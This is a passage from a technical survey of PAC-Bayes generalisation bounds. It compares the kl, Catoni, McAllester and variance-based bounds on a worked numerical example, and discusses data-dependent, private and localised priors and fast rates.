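The PAC-Bayes bound derived in this way covers only the one algorithm. We can recover the guarantee for all posteriors by applying the bound to a hypothetical algorithm that always outputs the maximising Q from the Donsker-Varadhan step. Nobody could run that algorithm, because it depends on the true risks, but the bound holds for it and, because its Q is the maximiser, for every other Q too. The single-draw bound still covers only an algorithm fixed in advance.

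In the bound in expectation, E_S[KL(Q‖P)] is a fixed number for a given algorithm and data distribution, so optimising λ adds no extra term. The average gap is then at most √(E_S[KL(Q‖P)]/(2n)). If P is the posterior averaged over all samples, this expected KL is the mutual information I(W;S).

Catoni also considered dropping the outer average and using the observed R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P) to choose between predictors. The constants are smaller than in a high-probability bound, but Catoni calls this "a hazardous business". One quantity can have a larger average than another and still be smaller on most samples.

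Zhang's inequality is more general than the one used here. It replaces R(w) with −(n/λ) ln E[exp(−λℓ/n)], where ℓ is the loss of w on a fresh example. The exponential moment is then exactly 1 for each w, even if the loss is unbounded. Assumptions about the loss are needed only to convert this quantity back into the risk. For losses between 0 and 1, the conversion adds at most λ/(8n) to the bound, which gives the linear bound again.

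### Other ways to measure the gap

The linear bound uses the plain difference R(Q) − R̂(Q). In 2009, Germain and co-authors showed that the proof works for any convex function of the two risks. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) gives a slightly more general form of their theorem. Let D(q,p) be a convex function of two numbers between 0 and 1, and let λ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

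D(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ/δ) ) / λ, where ξ = E_P E_S[ exp( λD(R̂(w), R(w)) ) ].

The proof uses the same steps with h(w) = λD(R̂(w), R(w)). D must be convex so that one extra application of Jensen's inequality shows that D at the average risks is at most the average of D. The theorem is still a standard starting point, for example in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026).

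What remains is to bound ξ for the chosen D. If D(q,p) = p − q, Hoeffding's inequality bounds ln ξ by λ²/(8n), and the theorem becomes the linear bound. Another choice is the KL divergence between two coin flips,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)),

with λ = n. Under the 0-1 loss, a predictor with risk p makes k errors on the sample with probability C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The factor exp(n kl(k/n‖p)) equals (k/n)^k (1−k/n)^(n−k) divided by p^k (1−p)^(n−k). In the product, the unknown p cancels. Summing over k gives

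ξ = Σ C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1−k/n)^(n−k),

whatever the risks of the predictors are. This sum lies between √n and 2√n, and a lemma by Andreas Maurer extends the upper bound to all losses between 0 and 1. Therefore

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

This bound has no free parameter, but the user has to solve for R(Q) numerically. In an example from *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, with a KL of 5 nats, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and an empirical risk of 0.30, the risk lies between 0.233 and 0.373. Pinsker's inequality, 2(q−p)² ≤ kl(q‖p), turns the bound into a square-root bound like McAllester's, with slightly better constants.

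Catoni's 2006 bound corresponds to D(q,p) = −ln(1 − (1−e^(−c))p) − cq, again with λ = n. Under the 0-1 loss, its ξ is exactly 1, so the ln(2√n) term disappears. But the user must fix the constant c in advance or use a grid, as with λ in the linear bound.

### A Gaussian example

Alquier applies the linear bound to a predictor with d real-valued parameters. Suppose moving the parameter vector by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most Lr. This is the Lipschitz condition, and it excludes the 0-1 loss. Let P and Q be the Gaussians from the earlier KL formula, where P has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and Q has mean m and standard deviation s.

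A draw from Q lies at an average distance of at most s√d from m, so R̂(Q) ≤ R̂(m) + Ls√d. A narrow posterior keeps this close to R̂(m) but has a larger KL. Alquier sets s = σ/√n, which makes the KL at most ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) ln n. Now consider only centres m with ‖m‖ ≤ B, for some B fixed in advance, and let

K = B²/(2σ²) + (d/2) ln n + ln(1/δ).

Nothing in K depends on the data, so λ = √(8nK) is allowed. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all such m,

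R(Q) ≤ R̂(m) + Lσ√(d/n) + √( K/(2n) ).

The Gibbs posterior with the same λ also satisfies this bound, because no Gaussian gives a smaller value of the linear bound than it does. But the Gibbs posterior can be a complicated distribution, while finding the best Gaussian only requires a search over m and s. Statisticians call that Gaussian a variational approximation.

When d is large, the last term is about √(d ln n/(4n)). Reducing it to 0.1 takes roughly 25,000 examples for 100 parameters and 500 million for a million parameters. With 10,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, the term is about 1.5, so the bound is vacuous for any loss between 0 and 1.

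Most of this KL comes from making Q narrower than P by a factor of √n in every direction, which adds about ½ ln n nats per parameter. If some parameters hardly affect the loss, a posterior with a separate width for each parameter can keep the prior's width for those, so each of them adds only its share of ‖m‖²/(2σ²) to the KL.

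## Which of the standard bounds is tightest?

For losses between 0 and 1, the standard PAC-Bayes bounds can give quite different guarantees for the same posterior. For example, if a posterior has an average training error of 2% on 10,000 examples and a KL divergence of 500 nats from the prior, the upper bounds on its risk at δ = 0.05 range from 10% to 20%.

### The Langford-Seeger-Maurer bound

Most of the other bounds follow from the one that measures the gap with kl(q‖p). John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved a version for the 0-1 loss in 2001, and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, gave it the form derived in the previous section:

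kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ b, where b = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

In the example, ln(2√n/δ) is 8.3, so b is 508.3/10,000, or 0.0508.

No simple formula solves this for R(Q). But kl(0.02‖p) rises steadily from zero to infinity as p goes from 0.02 to 1, so a computer can find the largest p with kl(0.02‖p) ≤ b by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the answer. Here p = 0.09 gives 0.043, which is too small, and p = 0.11 gives 0.060, which is too large, so the answer lies between them, at 0.0995. Twenty halvings locate it to within a millionth. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025), which still uses the bound in this form, also defines the smallest such p. In the example that is 0.0006, so the risk lies between 0.06% and 9.95%.

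The √n comes from the sum ξ in the proof. Its k-th term is C(n,k)(k/n)^k(1−k/n)^(n−k), the probability that a predictor with risk exactly k/n makes exactly k errors. Stirling's approximation, n! ≈ √(2πn)(n/e)^n, reduces this to √(n/(2πk(n−k))). Summing over k from 1 to n − 1 gives √(n/(2π)) times a sum that approaches the integral of 1/√(t(1−t)) from 0 to 1, which is π. These terms therefore add up to about √(πn/2), and the terms for k = 0 and k = n add 2. For 10,000 examples, ξ is about 127, and Maurer uses the simpler upper bound 2√n, which is 200.

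Earlier versions had ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n) and divided by n − 1. They would give 0.1000 in the example, and Maurer calls the improvement "not spectacular". The improvement looks better in terms of δ, because for the same numerical bound the failure probability falls by a factor of at least √n, which is 100 here.

### Simpler forms

As before, Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p−q)², gives McAllester's form:

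R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(b/2).

This gives 0.179. Pinsker's inequality is accurate when both error rates are near one half but loose when they are near zero. The true value of kl(0.02‖0.0995) is 0.0508, four times the inequality's lower bound of 0.0126.

A refined version states that kl(q‖p) ≥ (p−q)²/(2p) whenever q < p. It gives

R(Q) − R̂(Q) ≤ √(2R(Q)b).

R(Q) is on both sides, but this is only a quadratic inequality, and its solution is

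R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + b + √(b² + 2R̂(Q)b),

which is 0.139 in the example. Splitting the square root in two gives the looser but more readable form

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(2R̂(Q)b) + 2b,

which is 0.167. Tolstikhin and Seldin, in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*, use this form to explain why small training errors help. Alquier's survey prints it with 2n in place of n. That would give 0.103, but it doesn't follow from Maurer's inequality.

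Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, wanted a bound that is easy to minimise. The exact bound is not convex in Q, so a search for the best posterior can get stuck. They replaced √(2R(Q)b) with the larger quantity λR(Q)/2 + b/λ and rearranged:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + b/(λ(1 − λ/2)).

This holds for all Q and all λ between 0 and 2 simultaneously. Unlike the λ in the linear bound, this one may depend on the data, because the replacement is plain algebra applied to an inequality that already holds. The best value is

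λ = 2 / ( 1 + √(1 + 2R̂(Q)/b) ),

or 0.856 in the example. At the best λ the replacement loses nothing, so the result is 0.139, the same as the solution of the quadratic.

For fixed λ, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior proportional to P(w)exp(−λnR̂(w)). An algorithm can therefore alternate between this formula and the one for λ, and no step increases the bound. The bound is not jointly convex in Q and λ, so the procedure could stop at a local minimum. Thiemann and colleagues give conditions that rule this out, and in their experiments they found a single minimum even when the conditions failed. They trained many weak support vector machines on small subsamples and weighted them by minimising a version of the bound. The weighted combination was about as accurate as one support vector machine tuned by cross-validation, and much faster to train when the subsamples were small.

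A user can find a posterior Q by minimising a simpler, looser bound and then report the tighter value given by exactly inverting Maurer's inequality at Q. This does not increase δ, because Maurer's inequality holds simultaneously for every posterior.

### Why small training errors give a fast rate

With zero training error, kl(0‖p) is −ln(1−p), so the exact bound is 1 − e^(−b), which is slightly below b. Pinsker's form gives √(b/2). If the KL stays at 500 nats and the sample grows from 10,000 to 40,000, the exact bound falls from 0.050 to 0.013, while Pinsker's form only falls from 0.159 to 0.080. The exact bound shrinks roughly like 1/n, which is called a fast rate.

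The training error of a good predictor fluctuates less. For a predictor with risk p, its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)/n), which is largest at p = 1/2 and goes to zero with p. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take this into account. It bounds the probability that a predictor with 10% risk makes no errors on 10,000 examples by e^(−200), whereas the actual probability is 0.9^10,000, or about e^(−1,054). A posterior with a KL divergence of 500 nats from the prior can concentrate on a set of predictors with prior probability e^(−500). Hoeffding's inequality therefore can't exclude the possibility that this posterior consists of predictors with 10% risk that made no training errors by chance, but the exact probability is small enough to exclude it.

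At a training error of 2%, the example falls between the two rates. Quadrupling the sample size while keeping the KL fixed reduces the exact bound's margin over the training error from 0.080 to 0.031, a factor of 2.6. In practice the improvement is usually smaller, because the KL tends to grow with the sample size. Maurer describes faster-than-logarithmic growth as the generic case in machine learning.

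### Catoni's bound

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, avoids the ln(2√n) term. For any c > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −cR̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^(−c)).

The best posterior for a given c is the Gibbs posterior with λ = cn. In the example, the bound's smallest value is 0.0989, at c = 1.68. Fixing c = 1 in advance would give 0.107, and c = 0.5 would give 0.149.

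Catoni's bounds and Maurer's are closely related, because for q < p

kl(q‖p) = max over c > 0 of { −ln(1 − (1−e^(−c))p) − cq }.

Catoni's bound measures the gap with the expression in braces. Choosing the best c for this bound is therefore the same as inverting kl with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ). But the best c depends on the data, so using it requires a grid of c values, as with λ in the linear bound.

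With Catoni's geometric grid in powers of 2, the nearest value of λ in the example is 2^14. The grid adds ln(15 × 16), or 5.5 nats, and the resulting bound is 0.0996. Maurer's bound adds ln(2√n), or 5.3 nats, and needs no grid. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) reports that the kl bound is usually tighter in practice, because a user is unlikely to choose the best constant beforehand.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, apply the identity above to Maurer's inequality and obtain Catoni's bound for all c simultaneously, with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). At the best c, this bound equals the exact inversion, 0.0995, so it is no tighter. But the result shows that a Gibbs posterior also minimises the exact bound, with a λ that depends on the data.

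They also derive simpler forms. Since 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x, for all γ > 1 at once,

R(Q) ≤ γ ln(γ/(γ−1)) R̂(Q) + γb.

The best γ in the example is 1.24, which gives 0.104. There, one more percentage point of training error adds about two points to the bound, and 100 more nats of KL add about 1.2 points. A further relaxation removes γ:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + b + √(2R̂(Q)b).

This gives 0.116. It is as easy to calculate as the form that gives 0.167, but has b in place of 2b. It is the best choice here if you want a bound you can work out on a pocket calculator.

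### Using the variance

All of these bounds depend on the losses only through their average over the sample. If a regression loss is always close to 0.2, its sample average is a very reliable estimate of the expected loss, but the kl bound is the same as for a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time.

Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound also uses V̂, the sample variance of each predictor's losses, averaged under Q. It works in two steps. Let K be KL(Q‖P) plus a small logarithmic term, which is 6.9 in the example. The true variance, averaged in the same way, is at most

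V = V̂ + (1+c₂)√( V̂K/(2(n−1)) ) + 2c₂K/(n−1),

and then

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (1+c₁)√( (e−2)VK/n ).

The constants c₁ and c₂ must exceed 1, and the paper's experiments use 1.15 for both. V is capped at 1/4, the largest possible variance for a loss between 0 and 1. If K exceeds (e−2)Vn, the margin is 2K/n instead.

In the example this gives 0.196, worse than Pinsker's form. Under the 0-1 loss, a predictor with error rate q has variance q(1−q), which is almost q when q is small, so the variance adds little information. The large KL also loosens the bound, because the term 2c₂K/(n−1) alone is 0.117. But with a KL of 18 nats and a real-valued loss with mean 0.2 and sample variance 0.01, the margin is 0.014, compared with 0.030 for the exact kl bound. Tolstikhin and Seldin estimate that their bound can be tighter when the variance is below about 0.7 times the average loss. In their regression experiments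 on synthetic data, it was tighter once there were about 1,000 examples.

The table gives the results for the running example, and for the same case with no training errors.

| Bound | Training error 2% | Training error 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolstikhin and Seldin, with variance (0-1 loss) | 0.196 | 0.140 |
| McAllester's form (Pinsker) | 0.179 | 0.159 |
| R̂ + √(2R̂b) + 2b | 0.167 | 0.102 |
| Thiemann and colleagues, best λ | 0.139 | 0.102 |
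| R̂ + b + √(2R̂b) | 0.116 | 0.051 |
| Catoni, c = 1 fixed in advance | 0.107 | 0.078 |
| Maurer, exact inversion | 0.0995 | 0.050 |

### Can another comparison function do better?

Maurer's and Catoni's bounds both come from the general theorem, which allows any convex function D to measure the gap. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for any given dataset and posterior, no D gives a smaller value than the best Catoni bound, which is 0.0989 in the example.

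The proof uses the fact that D, being convex, is the upper envelope of its tangent planes. For each plane, the exponential moment of a coin-flip average has an exact formula, and the moment for D is at least as large as the moment for any of its planes, so D(q,p) can exceed kl(q‖p) by at most (ln ξ)/n. The theorem adds exactly (ln ξ)/n to the right-hand side, which offsets any gain from using D instead of kl.

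The value 0.0989 is a limit, and nobody has proved that it is a valid bound. Foong and colleagues call the kl bound without ln(2√n) the "conjectured" bound. They show that its average over datasets is no larger than that of any valid bound from the general theorem. It is an open problem whether some D always reaches it. Even the best Catoni bound with a fixed constant isn't always the tightest. In one numerical test, the dataset was equally likely to give a training error of 30% with a KL of 1, or 40% with a KL of 50. The kl bound had a smaller average there than any such Catoni bound, and a convex function that they trained as a small neural network did better than both.

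*Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) explains why kl is the right function. The best choice is the Cramér function, which describes how quickly the probability of an unusual sample average falls as n grows. For coin flips it is kl, and for Gaussian losses with variance σ² it is (q−p)²/(2σ²). For bounds in expectation, where tuning the constant does not loosen the bound, the paper proves the version without the logarithmic term.

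The conjectured bound, which is still unproven, is 0.0006 lower than Maurer's at 10,000 examples. The difference is much larger at 30 examples. With a training error of 2%, a KL of 1 nat and δ = 0.1, Maurer's bound is 0.232 and the conjectured one is 0.161.

### Small samples and held-out test sets

A held-out test set usually gives a much tighter bound on the risk when data are plentiful. If a predictor errs on 2% of 2,000 held-out examples, its risk is at most 2.9% with 95% confidence, compared with 9.95% in the running example. With only 30 examples, however, holding out even one seriously hurts training, whereas with a PAC-Bayes bound the algorithm can train on all of them.

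Foong and colleagues tested how tight PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds could be when everything was tuned for them. They used artificial classification problems with a single input variable and 30 or 60 examples. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such problems to produce the prior and the posterior, and in some runs D as well, to make the average PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. Other networks learned to produce predictors for a test-set bound.

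Maurer's bound was the loosest of the PAC-Bayes bounds. Catoni's bound, the learned D and the conjectured bound gave nearly identical results, so a better D could barely have tightened the bound on these problems. When 40% of the data was used to choose the prior, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff-type test-set bound, kl(R̂(w)‖R(w)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, where n is the size of the test set.

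But a test set allows a tighter bound than the Chernoff bound. Under the 0-1 loss, the number of test errors has a binomial distribution, so one can directly calculate the largest risk at which that many errors or fewer would still have probability δ. With one error on 18 test examples and δ = 0.1, the Chernoff bound is 0.244 and the binomial bound is 0.199. The binomial bound, with 12 of 30 examples used for training and 18 for testing, gave the tightest certificates of all. No choice of D can close this gap, because the conjectured bound is the Chernoff bound when Q equals P. Foong and colleagues leave open whether another kind of PAC-Bayes bound could match the binomial bound in that case.

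The test-set bound gave the tightest guarantee, but the predictors trained for it had roughly twice the actual risk of the PAC-Bayes ones at the same 40% split. The test-set bound is therefore the better choice here only when a guarantee matters more than accurate predictions. The problems were very simple, with Gaussian priors and posteriors, and Foong and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to realistic datasets.

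### Where improvement is still possible

For the 0-1 loss and samples in the thousands, there is little to gain from changing the comparison function. In the running example, removing the ln(2√n) term would lower the bound only from 0.0995 to 0.0989, while halving the KL term would lower it to 0.069.

For other losses, there is more room to improve on the kl bound. Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, consider the difference between two classifiers' errors, which is −1, 0 or 1 on each example. If the classifiers almost always agree, rescaling this difference to the interval from 0 to 1 puts its mean near 1/2, where kl is least sensitive. Wu and Seldin instead apply kl separately to the positive and negative parts of the difference.

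*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang et al., 2023) proves a bound that is tighter than Maurer's and also implies one like Tolstikhin and Seldin's, up to constants. The proof considers a gambler who bets on whether each loss will be above or below its true mean. The gambler cannot expect to make money, so a large profit is unlikely, and this limits how far the losses can stray from the mean. The profit depends on the individual losses as well as their average, so the method adapts to the variance.

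Another option is to replace the KL itself. In *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024) prove a bound in which, roughly, KL(Q‖P) is multiplied by the total variation distance between Q and P. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to the same set of predictors, so it is at most 1. The gain can be large if Q moves only a little of the prior's probability a long way. There may be hardly any gain for the Gaussians commonly used with neural networks. Two Gaussians of equal width with a KL of 500 nats have centres about 32 standard deviations apart, so they barely overlap and their total variation distance is practically 1.

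## How can the prior be chosen to shrink the bound?

The KL term usually makes up most of a PAC-Bayes bound, as in the previous section's running example, so a better prior can tighten the bound more than a better inequality can. The prior must be independent of the sample used to compute the bound, but it may depend on other data, or even on the unknown data distribution.

### Why generic priors are expensive

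For two Gaussians of equal width σ, the KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². If the prior is centred at zero, that distance is the full size of the trained weights, including whatever size they had before training. If the prior is centred at the random initial weights, it is only the distance that training moved them. Alquier notes that Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy chose the initial weights for this reason in 2017.

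Even so, small movements across many weights can add up to a large KL. Suppose training moves each of a million weights by a tenth of a prior standard deviation. Each weight then adds 0.005 nats, for a total of 5,000 nats. A wider prior would reduce this contribution, but the posterior would then have to be noisier, or the penalty for its being narrower than the prior would grow. For the KL to be small, "the prior must, in essence, predict the posterior", as Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) put it in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*.

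### Splitting the sample

Seeger's solution in 2002 was to learn the prior from one part of the sample and evaluate the bound on the rest. Call the parts S₁ and S₂, and let S₂ contain m examples. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting form of Maurer's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

kl(R̂₂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m,

where P₁ is the prior learned from S₁ and R̂₂ is the average loss on S₂. The proof doesn't change, because once S₁ is fixed, P₁ is an ordinary fixed prior and S₂ is a fresh sample. The posterior may still use all the data. Only the error estimate and the denominator must leave out S₁.

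Suppose the network above has 10,000 training examples, and the weights learned from half of them lie ten times closer to the final weights than the initial weights do. The KL then falls a hundredfold, from 5,000 nats to 50. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side falls from 0.50 to 0.012. If the error on the examples used for the bound is 2% in both cases, the bound on the true error falls from 45% to 4.9%. With half as many examples in the bound, each nat adds twice as much to the right-hand side, so the split helps if it cuts the KL by slightly more than half.

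A user can also prepare several priors and pick one after seeing the data. An equal mixture of k fixed priors is itself a fixed prior, and the posterior's KL divergence from the mixture exceeds its KL divergence from any one of the k priors by at most ln k. Choosing among twelve prior widths therefore adds at most 2.5 nats. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes this method for any countable set of priors.

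*PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) applied two learned priors to support vector machines, one learned from separate data and one, an "expectation prior", that needs none. The resulting bounds could be significantly tighter than the original PAC-Bayes bound.

### Priors that depend on the unknown distribution

Splitting leaves fewer examples for the bound. Catoni's alternative, called localisation, uses the whole sample and a prior that favours predictors with low true risk:

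P_β(w) proportional to P(w)exp(−βR(w)).

Nobody can compute P_β, because R is unknown. But it doesn't depend on the sample, so the theorems allow it, and the remaining task is to bound KL(Q‖P_β) by something observable. Let P̂_β be the same distribution with R̂ in place of R, and write gap(Q) for R(Q) − R̂(Q). Expanding both KL divergences and applying the Donsker-Varadhan formula gives, for every sample and every Q,

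KL(Q‖P_β) ≤ KL(Q‖P̂_β) + β( gap(Q) − gap(P_β) ).

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The gap of P_β is zero on average, because P_β ignores the sample. Now put this inequality into the bound in expectation from the section on modern proofs, with λ = 2β. Half of the average gap(Q) then appears on the right-hand side, and moving it to the left gives

E_S[gap(Q)] ≤ β/(2n) + E_S[KL(Q‖P̂_β)]/β.

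The bound now penalises the posterior only for its divergence from P̂_β, which already depends on the data. If Q is P̂_β itself, the average gap is at most β/(2n), however many parameters there are. With 10,000 examples and β = 500, this is 0.025. Catoni starts from a sharper inequality and bounds the average risk by the average training error divided by 1 − 2β/n. With the same numbers, a training error of 2% gives a risk of at most about 2.2%. Reaching a training error of 2% is difficult, however, because a small β keeps P̂_β close to the original prior.

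Catoni also proves high-probability versions, but they have two parameters to tune, and Alquier knew of no application to neural networks.

Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, developed the idea further. Their best-known result concerns the Gibbs posterior Q = P̂_λ with prior P_λ. The observable KL is then zero, which leaves KL(Q‖P_λ) ≤ λ(gap(Q) − gap(P_λ)). Maurer's bound and Pinsker's inequality limit both gaps in terms of the KL, and solving for the KL gives

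KL(Q‖P_λ) ≤ λ√(2L/n) + λ²/(2n), where L = ln(2√n/δ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 91 nats for λ = 1,000 and about 5,400 nats for λ = 10,000. The number of parameters doesn't appear here either.

But the right-hand side doesn't depend on the data, so the bound must also hold when the labels are random, as Dziugaite and Roy (2018) point out in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with both true and random labels. With random labels, the networks began to overfit heavily once λ exceeded the number of training examples, so the bound must be useless for larger λ, even though the networks trained on true labels still generalised well at those values.

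### Private priors

Dziugaite and Roy instead kept the KL term and let the prior depend on the whole sample, but only weakly. A theorem in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024) gives the price of using any data-dependent prior P_S. For any function F of the predictor and the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

E_Q[F(w,S)] ≤ KL(Q‖P_S) + ln E_S E_{P_S}[exp(F(w,S))] + ln(1/δ).

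When the prior depends on the sample, something other than Hoeffding's inequality must bound the middle term. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) makes the same point with a general template that allows data-dependent priors.

Differential privacy provides one such limit. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. If such a procedure chooses the prior P_S, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

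kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(4√n/δ) )/n + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ)/(2n) ).

The proof uses the fact, from earlier work on private algorithms, that an event involving both the sample and a private output has probability at most e^k p + δ/2. Here p is the event's probability if the two were independent, and k = nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(4/δ)/2). Applying Maurer's bound with failure probability e^(−k)δ/2 cancels the factor e^k. This adds k to the numerator, and k/n is the sum of the two terms in ε.

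With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 adds 0.0065 to the right-hand side, as much as 65 nats of KL would. ε = 1 adds 0.51, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. One way to get a private prior is to draw a single set of weights from a Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature λ and centre a Gaussian on it. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the draw is 2λ/n-differentially private, so λ can be as large as 500 when ε = 0.1.

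Sampling exactly from a Gibbs posterior is impractical for neural networks, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise. They proved that the bound needs only a small correction if the resulting centre is close to a private one. On MNIST they used λ = 1,000 for the prior and larger values for the posterior.

| λ for the posterior | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
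|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 1 |

The private prior gives a better bound in every row, but that bound gets worse as the network improves. These figures also aren't strict certificates, because they rely on the assumption that the noisy training had nearly converged. Dziugaite and Roy had no way to check this assumption, which sample splitting doesn't need.

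### The Bernstein condition and fast rates

The choice of prior also affects oracle bounds. These can shrink like 1/n even when w*, the best predictor in the class, makes errors, if the Bernstein condition holds. Write ℓ(w) for the loss of w on a fresh example. The condition requires a constant K such that, for every w,

E[(ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*))²] ≤ K( R(w) − R(w*) ).

So a predictor that is almost as good as w* must have nearly the same loss as w* on most examples. Comparing the two on a sample then involves little noise.

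Under the 0-1 loss, the condition holds with K = 1 if w* never errs. It can also hold with noisy labels. Suppose the labels are binary, a fifth of them are flipped at random, and w* predicts the more likely label for every input. When w and w* disagree, w is wrong 80% of the time and w* is wrong 20% of the time. The excess risk is therefore 0.6 times the probability of disagreement, and K = 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the two labels are almost equally likely for some inputs, K can be much larger, or the condition can fail. Alquier also proves that the condition holds for losses that are Lipschitz and strongly convex.

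To get the fast rate, replace Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which takes variance into account, and apply it to the difference between the losses of w and w*. Let c be the larger of 2K and 1, and set λ = n/c. Then

E_S[ exp( λ( ½(R(w) − R(w*)) − (R̂(w) − R̂(w*)) ) ) ] ≤ 1.

The variance term has used up half of the excess risk, but there is no longer a λ²/(8n) to balance. This allows λ to be proportional to n instead of √n. The usual change of measure then gives, for the Gibbs posterior Q_λ,

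E_S[R(Q_λ)] − R(w*) ≤ 2 min over Q of { R(Q) − R(w*) + c KL(Q‖P)/n }.

For 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, the bound on the average excess risk is 0.018 when K = 1, 0.031 in the example with flipped labels, and 0.048 without the Bernstein condition. A weaker form of the condition, with the excess risk raised to the power 1/κ, gives the rate n^(−κ/(2κ−1)), which slows from 1/n at κ = 1 towards 1/√n as κ grows.

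### How localisation removes a logarithm

With real-valued parameters, the oracle bound has an extra factor of ln n, because Q must concentrate near w* and the original prior charges for this. Catoni measures the difficulty of a problem by the smallest number d_P such that, for every β > 0, the average excess risk under P_β is at most d_P/β. In a regular model, where the risk is quadratic around a single minimum, it is roughly half the number of parameters. The bound above then becomes

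E_S[R(Q_λ)] − R(w*) ≤ 2c d_P( 1 + ln(n/(c d_P)) ) / n.

Repeating the proof with the localised prior P_{λ/4} gives

E_S[R(Q_λ)] − R(w*) ≤ min over Q of { 3(R(Q) − R(w*)) + 4c KL(Q‖P_{λ/4})/n }.

Setting Q = P_{λ/4} makes the KL term zero, and by the definition of d_P, the excess risk of this Q is at most 4d_P/λ. The right-hand side is therefore at most 12c d_P/n, with no logarithm. The learning algorithm is still the Gibbs posterior built from the original prior P, and only the analysis uses P_{λ/4}.

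The localised bound has a larger constant than the ordinary one. With K = 1 and d_P = 10, the localised bound is 0.24 at 1,000 examples and the ordinary bound is 0.20. The localised bound is tighter only above about 3,000 examples, and at a million it is half as large as the ordinary one. Catoni warns that the asymptotically better bounds are looser for small samples and recommends trying the simplest ones first. Whether a sample is small depends on the number of examples relative to the complexity of the model.

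### Replacing the parameter count

Neural networks are not regular models, because many different weight settings compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to study such models. The theory replaces half the parameter count with the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which describes how quickly the prior probability of near-optimal predictors shrinks as the allowed excess risk goes to zero. For two parameters a and b, an excess risk of a² + b² has an RLCT of 1, which is half the number of parameters. If the excess risk is a², b does not affect it and the RLCT is 1/2.

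Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, turned this into a finite-sample bound. Their main assumption is a version of the Bernstein condition that also covers some unbounded losses. For constants L and b, every w, and every t between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b), it requires

E[ exp( t( ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*) − (R(w) − R(w*)) ) ) ] ≤ exp( t²L(R(w) − R(w*))/2 ).

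For a Gibbs posterior with λ = ωn, where 0 < ω < min(2/L, 1/(2b)), the excess risk is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2/( (1 − ωL/2)ωn ) · ( RLCT · ln n + ln(2/δ) + C ).

C doesn't depend on n. The RLCT is at most half the number of parameters and can be much smaller. One application is matrix completion, which fills in a low-rank matrix from a few noisy entries. For a 1,000 × 100 matrix of true rank 2, modelled as a product of two matrices with inner dimension 10, the formula gives an RLCT of 1,490, compared with 5,500 for half the number of parameters. For regression with ReLU networks, the RLCT is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. This result requires that the chosen network can represent the true function exactly, and the proof also assumes bounded outputs and light-tailed noise.

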